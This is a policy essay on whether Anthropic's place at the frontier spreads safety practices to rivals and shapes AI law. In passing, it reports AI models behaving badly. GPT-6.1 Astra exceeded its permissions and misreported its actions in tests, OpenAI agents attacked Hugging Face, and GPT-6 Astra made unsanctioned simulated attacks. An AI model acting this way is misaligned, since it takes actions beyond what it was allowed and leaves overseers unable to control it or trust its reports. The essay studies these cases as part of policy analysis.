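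But this is an argument for some frontier company to do safety research, and several already do. Google and OpenAI found and disclosed the problems in their own training runs, and both would be at the frontier if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic's presence is necessary only if it finds things its rivals would miss or not disclose, or if its example is part of the reason they look. Hacker Opus is some evidence for the first possibility, since Anthropic spent money making one of its own models worse to learn from it, though a rival could have run the same experiment on its own training tasks. The second depends on whether safety practices spread between companies.

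Counting the safety papers each kind of institution publishes wouldn't show whether safety research needs the most capable models. Shone and Dunlap worked on models that anyone can download, but their papers would count as frontier-company research.

A better test would have outside researchers study the best open-weight models, then record which behaviours they expect in the next generation of closed models, how often, and which safeguards will catch them. Companies would then run the same experiments on their newest unreleased models, with outside evaluators checking the training records. If the predictions mostly held, safety researchers could work a few months behind the frontier and lose little. If safeguards that had worked on open-weight models kept failing on the new ones, researchers would need the newest models, or at least full access to them. Anthropic's claim that safety researchers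 need a company of their own would be hard to deny if outside evaluators with full access still kept missing dangers that its staff had caught.

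## Do safety measures spread to rivals, and does the leader spread them further?

If Google and OpenAI look for faults in their training runs partly because Anthropic does, Anthropic deserves some credit for what they find. To credit its position at the frontier as well, three things would have to be true: a rival adopted a practice, it did so because of Anthropic's example, and the same example would have had less effect from a company further back. Evidence of adoption is fairly good, because companies usually announce new safeguards. Anthropic's influence is harder to show, because companies seldom explain their reasons and hardly ever credit a competitor.

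Rivals might copy a safety measure because Anthropic has made it cheap and useful, or because they want to win back the recruits, customers or praise it has brought Anthropic.

### Training methods that also improved the product

The most widely copied safety technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published the modern version in 2017. They wanted a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down.

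In January 2022, OpenAI used human feedback to train a language model called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed in November, and by the middle of 2023 Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had all trained assistants with human feedback. Any company that wanted a chatbot to follow instructions had a reason to adopt the technique, whatever it thought about safety. The technique also helped make chatbots good enough to sell, so the spread of a safety technique can intensify a race between AI companies.

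Anthropic published Constitutional AI, the method based on written principles, in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic had no public product at the time. The method replaces much of the human labelling with AI judgments, which are cheaper. Google researchers reported in 2023 that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback on tasks such as summarising text. In its December 2024 report on its V3 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek credited Constitutional AI with better results on tests of subjective quality.

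That month, OpenAI published a method for training models to reason about written safety rules. The method resembles Constitutional AI, but that doesn't prove OpenAI copied it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, that companies can implement such techniques differently and still get equivalent results. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell what a rival has adopted, let alone where it got the idea.

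Both methods spread because they saved money or improved the product. Neither shows that rivals will copy a measure with a substantial safety tax.

### Filters that block dangerous requests

Filters are a harder test of whether safety measures spread, because they use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. These filters, called classifiers, are additional models or detectors that check what a user asks or what the main model answers, and stop anything dangerous. OpenAI had offered developers an automated filter for harmful text since 2022. Anthropic's contribution was to build filters that hold up against people trying hard to get past them, and then to reduce the computing power they needed.

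Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to about 4%, but added about 24% to the cost of running the model. A year later, Anthropic had reduced the added cost to roughly 1%. This is the kind of work Karnofsky most wants the company to do.

Anthropic began using classifiers against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025. In a review of its safety policy the following February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "some companies" had since introduced similar ones, but didn't name them. OpenAI is probably one of them. It released an agent in July 2025 with monitors that screened conversations about biology, and by September 2026 classifiers were a standard part of its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 had classifiers that examined the model's internal activity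 for signs of cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorised.

OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. So at least one of Anthropic's main rivals now accepts, as Anthropic does, that its safeguards will visibly inconvenience some users. But OpenAI might well have built the filters without Anthropic's example, because both companies' models had reached a worrying level of skill in biology at about the same time, and both had policies that called for stronger safeguards at that level. Anthropic may have helped by showing that a company could run such filters and keep growing, though OpenAI has not given that as a reason.

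### How safety frameworks spread

Frontier safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, have the best-documented history. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says the idea came from METR, which does not develop frontier models. Karnofsky, who helped develop it, told 80,000 Hours that in 2023 companies were showing some interest in being seen as responsible, and that he and METR looked for commitments the companies might adopt. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023.

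OpenAI announced in October that it was developing its own, and launched it on 18 December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's review describes both as following "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight. The order still fits Anthropic's account, and OpenAI clearly knew about the idea. In its October announcement, it compared its existing procedures with features "often discussed in the context of responsible scaling policies".

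The same announcement gives other reasons. OpenAI presented its plan as part of its work on voluntary commitments it and other companies had made to the White House in July, and discussed the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host. OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint board that had to approve the release of sufficiently capable models and had reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI also hoped to set an example. Its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, said he hoped "everyone will do some form of this", according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

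Most of the later adopters came after governments got involved. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined them later. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all released their first frameworks in February 2025. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, adding Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA to the six already named. GovAI's count of thirteen also includes the Shanghai AI Lab.

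Example alone may therefore explain why two companies adopted safety frameworks, while government pressure probably explains much of the rest. But governments could ask for something specific because a few companies had already produced it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, by Williams and Freund, says that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Laws in several places now require large developers to publish a framework, so newer adoptions are weak evidence that companies follow each other's example. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps its older voluntary framework for practices that may go further.

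The parts of a safety policy most likely to interrupt a company's business have spread least. METR found that all twelve policies included safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release. Eight set conditions for halting development, which the policies of Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere did not. Seven companies said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it; a company that doesn't do this can easily underestimate the danger. The policies also cover different risks. Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware and discrimination, so counting it alongside Anthropic's overstates how far Anthropic's approach has spread.

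This history suggests that a company doesn't have to be in first place for its safety practices to spread. The idea came from METR, a non-profit, and the first company to try it, Anthropic, was still behind OpenAI at the time. But METR couldn't demonstrate the idea by itself because it had no frontier models to apply such a policy to, so it needed a serious developer to go first.

### What hiring data can show

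Rivals may also copy a practice to win back recruits. Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the practice "X" and names no company that changed its policy, so outsiders can't check the claim. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it.

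This works only if candidates care about the practice and say so, and the rival responds by changing its conduct rather than offering more money. Hiring figures are evidence about only the first of these steps.

The best-known figures on staff moves between AI companies come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses careers in technology. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

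Anthropic's advantage looks smaller when the figures include moves to and from all employers. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* reports that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it lost them. OpenAI's ratio was 2.18, and Meta's was 2.07 in a year when it made enormous pay offers. Google's was 1.17, but a large established company shouldn't be expected to grow as fast as a start-up.

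These numbers show that engineers liked Anthropic, but not whether its safety practices were the reason. SignalFire itself expected some movement towards "the hot new startup". Nolan also reports that the company offered flexible working, and that employees valued its intellectual debate and the freedom it gave researchers. Its models were popular with the programmers it wanted to hire. Safety mattered to some recruits. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" first, but we can't infer from his case how many others moved for the same reason.

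By the summer of 2026, money had become a bigger factor in recruitment. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that Amodei was worried about people joining for the money and not the mission. Researchers also said they cared about computing power and influence over what a company builds. Frontier companies have an advantage in both, so being near the frontier probably does help with recruitment. But losing a researcher to a company with more chips gives a rival a reason to buy chips, not to improve its safeguards.

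To test this properly, researchers would need to record why candidates turned down each company, then check whether those companies changed the practices the candidates complained about. Anthropic could publish part of this record without naming anyone. Until it or a rival does, the recruiting mechanism is plausible, but almost all the evidence for it is Amodei's own account.

### Pledges that someone checks

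Pressure can also come from outside the industry, as in the campaign for cage-free eggs that Karnofsky described to 80,000 Hours. Animal welfare activists had been handing out vegan leaflets and protesting with fake blood. They had more success when they asked individual companies for a pledge, because ten protesters outside a business could be enough to get one. Each pledge made the next easier to get. The campaigners came back when companies broke their pledges, and Karnofsky thinks this continuing pressure is part of why companies kept as many as they did. He doesn't suggest that the biggest or best food company had to go first.

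Karnofsky expects AI companies to be more willing to ignore a few protesters. Pressure might work better through the press, by changing how employees feel about their employer. Wiblin objected that this had not worked on xAI. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, started calling itself Hitler and making antisemitic remarks. The press covered this heavily, but xAI kept hiring. Karnofsky replied that even xAI takes some precautions and has a safety framework. That is true, but publishing a framework is much easier than changing a company's culture.

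Checks on AI companies' promises have found similarly mixed results. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitment had not published a framework by December 2025. In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their public conduct. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on their promise to protect model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model.

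A company could be protecting its weights without describing how, so these scores partly measure how much companies disclose. Still, they suggest that companies across an industry can adopt a promise much faster than they do the work needed to keep it.

### What Anthropic thinks its policy achieved

Karnofsky's verdict on safety frameworks in July 2025 was "significant good and some significant bad". Some of the good was inside Anthropic. Its security team got more staff after telling managers it could not meet the new policy without them. The company also gave its classifiers the priority they needed because the policy required stronger protection against misuse. Karnofsky also thought regulators were borrowing from the frameworks.

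Karnofsky also said several companies had made commitments that were unreasonable or that they wouldn't really follow. For instance, some had promised very strong security partly to stop a lone terrorist from stealing a model's weights. He thought someone with the resources to steal and run a large model would have easier ways to do harm. If other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, they may have copied its mistakes as well as its good ideas.

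Anthropic also reported mixed results in its February 2026 review. It counted the spread of frameworks and classifiers as a success, but said its policy had largely failed to create agreement about the risks. Anthropic had planned to add safeguards when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and to use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, because someone who knows the biology may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time it finished. Anthropic concluded that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A higher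 rank among AI companies would not have solved this problem, because Anthropic already had an audience but lacked convincing evidence.

The review is Anthropic's assessment of itself, so its claims of success need more caution than its admissions of failure. But Anthropic published it on the same day it announced it was dropping its commitment to pause, so it also had a reason to say that rivals had failed to follow its lead.

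### Promises that depend on what rivals do

The GovAI brief describes how lower safety standards could also spread. Companies often measure marginal risk, which is how much danger a model adds compared with some baseline. A common baseline is the danger without any AI model, but Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks explicitly or implicitly consider risk relative to competitors' models. A company might then weaken its safeguards because a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

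Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024, it broadened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google added a similar exception in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included less explicit versions in their first frameworks, published in the same period. The timing suggests that rivals may have copied the exception from Anthropic, about as strongly as it suggests that they copied the frameworks themselves.

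Such provisions have a reasonable purpose, since a company's strict filter may protect nobody if a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model. OpenAI also promises to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

But a company first has to judge how capable the rival's model is, when it can barely measure its own, and then judge safeguards that the rival may be keeping secret. Even if it gets both right, some dangers grow with the number of users, so a second badly protected model adds to the harm done by the first. Criminals can also combine two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues point out that no regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

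They describe two ways for standards to fall. One reckless company could trigger several others to weaken their safeguards at once, or each company could make changes that are too small to matter on their own but add up. As an invented example, suppose every company accepts up to 2% more risk than its rivals currently do. If they take turns raising the risk by the full 2%, it will have risen by more than a fifth after ten steps, although no company broke its own rule.

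Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. The 2026 version makes this dependence on rivals more prominent. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts from a more modest set and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but OpenAI became stricter in the following months.

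### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful test, because it was expensive and no law required it. The model was due in October, and OpenAI cancelled the release on the eve of its annual developer conference. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had exceeded its permissions and, in some tests, had failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

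Someone who credits Anthropic's example can point to its June release of a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model at cyberattacks. Anthropic's head of product management called the company "deliberately more conservative" about that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Amodei had also called for a slower pace earlier in September, as had Altman.

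In August, OpenAI slowed work on the earlier GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" skill at cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* explains that this is the top level in the framework OpenAI first wrote in 2023. If Anthropic's policy helped prompt that framework, it also contributed indirectly to the August slowdown. But the problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were dishonesty and a tendency to exceed its instructions, not a new level of skill at cyberattacks.

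OpenAI gives a more direct explanation for its stricter standards. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and rebuilt its security. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the company's stronger alignment requirements to that incident and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model OpenAI held back to meet its standards.

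OpenAI was also under pressure from outside. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* lists a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents due that week, and a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general was trying to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

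An embarrassing accident and the threat of government action are enough to explain OpenAI's decision to shelve its model. Anthropic's conduct may have made the decision easier by showing that a company could delay a model and keep its customers, but OpenAI has published nothing that attributes the decision to Anthropic's influence. The order of events could even suggest that Anthropic copied OpenAI, because Anthropic announced a delay to its own training in late November, two months after OpenAI shelved its model, but the dates alone don't prove that.

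The market's reaction to OpenAI's delay also counts against Amodei's claim that customers reward responsible behaviour. If a careful decision leaves customers without a product they want, they may reward whichever company has one ready. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day. Jackson feared that Anthropic might exploit the delay, and that companies further behind would have an even stronger reason to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models.

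### Whether rivals copy the leader more

None of these measures had to come from the leading company. Constitutional AI and the first safety framework both came from Anthropic when it was behind OpenAI, though not far behind. No comparable practice seems to have spread to the leading group from a company further back, such as Naver or Cohere. This fits the view that a developer needs to be close enough to the lead for rivals to take it seriously, and that it gains less from being first than from being close.

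Anthropic similarly promises in its current policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. Williams and Freund think this supports a race to the top. Because the condition concerns effectiveness and cost, a company in fifth place could in principle set the standard for the leader.

The best evidence that a higher rank helps comes from September 2026. Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and within three weeks the White House accord, whose signatories included five other companies, had recommended similar steps. No earlier Anthropic proposal had gained such wide support so quickly. But the accord was voluntary and only recommended these steps, so companies may not adopt them. The incidents at OpenAI had also just made outside scrutiny much more attractive to everyone.

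Anthropic's newer practices offer a fairer comparison with 2023, when OpenAI launched a framework similar to Anthropic's three months after Anthropic did. Anthropic was much closer to the front in February 2026, when it promised to publish regular Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead. In March, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company did this in a structured way. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but it described them as part of its own stricter process and did not mention Anthropic. If leading greatly increased a company's influence, rivals should have copied the Risk Reports at least as quickly as in 2023.

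## Does a frontier position buy influence over law and policy?

A company that can't persuade its rivals to copy a safeguard can ask a government to require it. Every developer the law covers then bears the same burden, including those that don't care about looking responsible.

A leading AI company can help such a law along by lobbying for it and by following the rule before anyone has to, which shows lawmakers that a business can survive under it. Its public support also counts for more than most, because it would have to comply with the law itself. Officials ask it for advice too, because few people outside these companies know how frontier models behave. Of these kinds of influence, only the demand for advice depends much on having excellent models. Any serious competitor can show that a rule is workable, and lobbying money comes from revenue.

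### How safety frameworks became law in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, legally requires practices that Anthropic had hoped to spread by example. Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish safety policies, disclose their risk analyses, report safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Companies that break these rules can be fined.

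Anthropic had already helped shape an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024 to prevent AI catastrophes. Wiener amended it partly at Anthropic's request, and Amodei then gave it guarded backing, as Campus Technology reported in *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). One amendment removed the state attorney general's power to sue a company over poor safety practices before a catastrophe happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

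In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained his mixed feelings about SB 1047. Anthropic had learned from its own safety policy that requirements written in advance can take up 95% of a company's compliance work while mattering very little, and can miss the biggest risks. Because a law is harder to correct than a company's own policy, Anthropic wanted lawmakers to start with transparency.

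Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, did roughly that. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September 2025, while saying it would prefer federal rules. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. OpenAI warned lawmakers that they might create "the CEQA of AI innovation", referring to a California environmental law that many people blame for blocking new housing. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported Anthropic's reply that the bill would simply formalise what it and other companies already did. Anthropic had published its first framework two years earlier and had kept growing, which showed that such a rule was workable and made it hard for opponents to argue that no business could comply.

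But others did most of the advocacy for the bill. The advocacy groups Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, and a group of academics that Newsom had convened after his veto also recommended transparency rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill in the week of the final vote. The endorsement may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

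Anthropic's larger contribution probably came in 2023, when it wrote the first framework and gave lawmakers something specific to require. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic also became the first major company to explain how it would comply with California's law. Anthropic did not need the best model to do either of these things.

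The law has a weakness carried over from the frameworks. A developer has to publish its policy and follow it, but mostly decides what the policy commits it to. Anthropic was therefore free to drop its commitment to pause, which it did in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect.

### Asking for the power to block models

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground, and argued that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside his essay, proposed limiting the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Repeat violators would pay rising penalties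 tied to their worldwide revenue.

Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had made the risks undeniable. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The Trump administration had put fast innovation first, but in early May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been in place since 2024.

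If Mythos helped to change officials' minds, Anthropic's frontier position affected policy, but more because its model was dangerous than because of its advice. Any company that built such a model first would have alarmed officials, whatever its motives. A safety-focused company might differ from others in what it disclosed about the model and what it then asked governments to do.

The 80,000 Hours interview with Karnofsky in July 2025 discussed whether Anthropic is vocal enough about strong regulation. Karnofsky thinks evidence does more than warnings to create political will, and Amodei's explanation of his own caution is consistent with that view. Amodei says that until 2026 Anthropic concentrated on transparency laws, limits on chip exports and data about jobs because these "felt like all that was possible". That may well be right, but a company does little to make other measures possible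 if it waits until they already are before asking for them.

### Who wrote the White House accord

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed on a plan for a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The new body would have tested advanced models for cyber and other security risks before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and senior officials in the administration supported the plan.

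Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told President Trump in a mid-August call that he opposed the proposed body, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk also objected. All three warned Trump that the body would give the most advanced companies too much power, and the plan was shelved, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, Amodei sotto pressione alla Casa Bianca sui rischi IA*.

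This is the best available test of whether a frontier position gives companies influence over federal policy, and the leading companies lost. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two strongest sets of models at the time, and Google sided with them. Their opponents were a chipmaker and two companies with weaker models, but Trump shared the opponents' dislike of strict rules. The opponents also cited the two companies' lead as an argument against the plan, which they could not have done if universities had proposed it.

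Zuckerberg then supplied the alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the accord to a conversation he had at a state dinner. He was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Microsoft and Amazon sent their leaders to the White House lunch on 29 September but did not sign the accord.

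The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, outside evaluators and board oversight, but sets no deadline or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* also says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Amodei's own promise to admit outside evaluators may have influenced the contents, but this is harder to believe because Zuckerberg was an author and had just helped defeat a stronger form of outside testing. He may have favored a voluntary promise of audits partly to avoid stronger testing.

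Amodei had access to Trump, but the people who agreed with Trump got the text they wanted. Amodei dined with Trump two days before the lunch, but Trump had said only hours earlier that his position on AI was "Let's go and let's win", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Let’s go and let’s win*. After the executives had agreed to sign, Huang and others asked Amodei why he kept warning the public about AI, and he answered that it was important to be honest, according to Stan (2026) in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*.

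### The draft bill that leaked in October

On 16 October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal law. The company said the draft represented its June proposals, but the two differ in several ways, as the table shows. The table's right-hand column draws on CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

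| | June proposal | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The government, drawing on an outside assessment | A federal judge in Washington, and only if the Commerce Department asks |
| Which dangers count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that worsens the other three | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
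| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the proposal | The law would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House that summer. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects their objections. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was among the mildest critics. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and liked that it would give auditors continuous work and better access to information. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns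 and on the government's power to write new rules. He was also surprised that auditors wouldn't need a licence, because auditors who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI was much angrier. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by showing that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin also read the draft as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend an AI model, so he thought it would make it harder for courts to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. Eight states were already trying to use such powers by suing OpenAI for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards.

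In June, Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law similar to SB 53, argued that the draft was weaker than the June proposal and in places weaker than the state laws it would replace, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have overridden any state laws.

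Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded two days after the leak. He said the company would rewrite the section on state law to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. On blocking, he defended a meaningful burden of proof as a protection against abuse, but agreed that "the bar can’t be so high that the power never gets used". He said the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came from California law and that Anthropic would reconsider them. He also pointed to two additions since June, which would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model and require developers to report a model that escaped its test environment and got into outside systems.

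thezvi welcomed the power over internal use but rejected most of the rest. Cimino had compared the emergency procedure to workplace safety law, where a court can act quickly. Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary ones, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also pointed out that a company circulating a bill is showing what it will settle for, and that lawmakers may treat this as the starting point for bargaining.

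If he is right, Anthropic's reputation could make a law weaker. A legislator who wants strict rules has to explain why she is asking for more than what the company best known for worrying about AI supports. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with SB 1047, where the change most directly traceable to Anthropic removed a power to act before a disaster. Influence over legislation reduces risk only if the company asks for the right things, and a company with a lot to lose from strict enforcement may not ask for them.

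### What prominence costs

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it frightens people to get favourable rules. In October he added that the draft bill would burden start-ups. The size limits in the June proposal address much of this criticism, since the proposal would not cover a company with $20 million in revenue.

The other version of the charge is that Anthropic wants rules too weak to constrain it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) describes the draft as an attempt to concentrate power over AI in one agency of a fairly friendly government. It also reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that it spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year on policies favouring data centres. The draft gives this charge some support, because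 it would let developers pay unlicensed evaluators and let only one department go to court, which would suit any frontier company.

The administration has not been "friendly" to Anthropic, though. In February 2026 the company fell out with the US Defense Department over restrictions it wanted on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the administration banned it from the Pentagon. In June the government, citing security, forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

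The Pentagon wanted Claude because it was a strong model, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power. But several rivals had models nearly as good, and the department could do without Anthropic. Bargaining power over a customer may be the one kind of influence that depends heavily on being in first place, because a customer has to accept a company's terms only if nobody else can do the work. Even then, a government can try to coerce the company instead of making concessions.

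In his June essay, Amodei asked Congress to act on both issues. He proposed banning the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, while accepting that democracies might need them against foreign enemies. He also wanted to stop agencies from buying Americans' data from private companies and analysing it in bulk. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, so the company had not yet obtained through legislation the limits it had failed to get from the Pentagon.

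These disputes may also explain the weakest part of the draft bill. Bullock noted that emergency shutdowns and broad rule-making are the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will. That fear was reasonable after the events of February and June, but it means that Anthropic's prominence had given it a private reason to resist the power that Amodei says governments need.

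### Companies with other aims, and groups with no models

Any large AI company seems to get a hearing from policymakers, even if it doesn't give safety as its main purpose. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal policy in June 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss how to regulate frontier models, while smaller developers complained that the rules were being kept private. The invitations gave officials a chance to hear from Anthropic, which wanted stricter rules, and the same chance to hear from Nvidia's Huang, who wants no new AI laws.

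Access to the president can also lose its value quickly. After Democrats won the November midterm elections, the White House cancelled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). Before the vote, Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the campaign.

Groups that don't build AI models have also had considerable influence on legislation. Encode AI and its allies sponsored SB 53 when most of the industry opposed it. In New York, Bores took much of his advice on the RAISE Act from people who work on AI safety. Both chambers passed it in 2025 while Anthropic was still complaining that the bill's main definitions were too broad or unclear. Amodei's essay lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. Anthropic may have helped later, but the legislature passed the bill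 without its endorsement.

The quarrel over the leaked draft also suggests that outsiders can have influence. Within two days, critics with no models and little money got Anthropic, one of the most valuable companies in the world, to promise to rewrite its bill. This worked partly because Anthropic cares what safety advocates think, and the same criticism might not have changed Meta's position.

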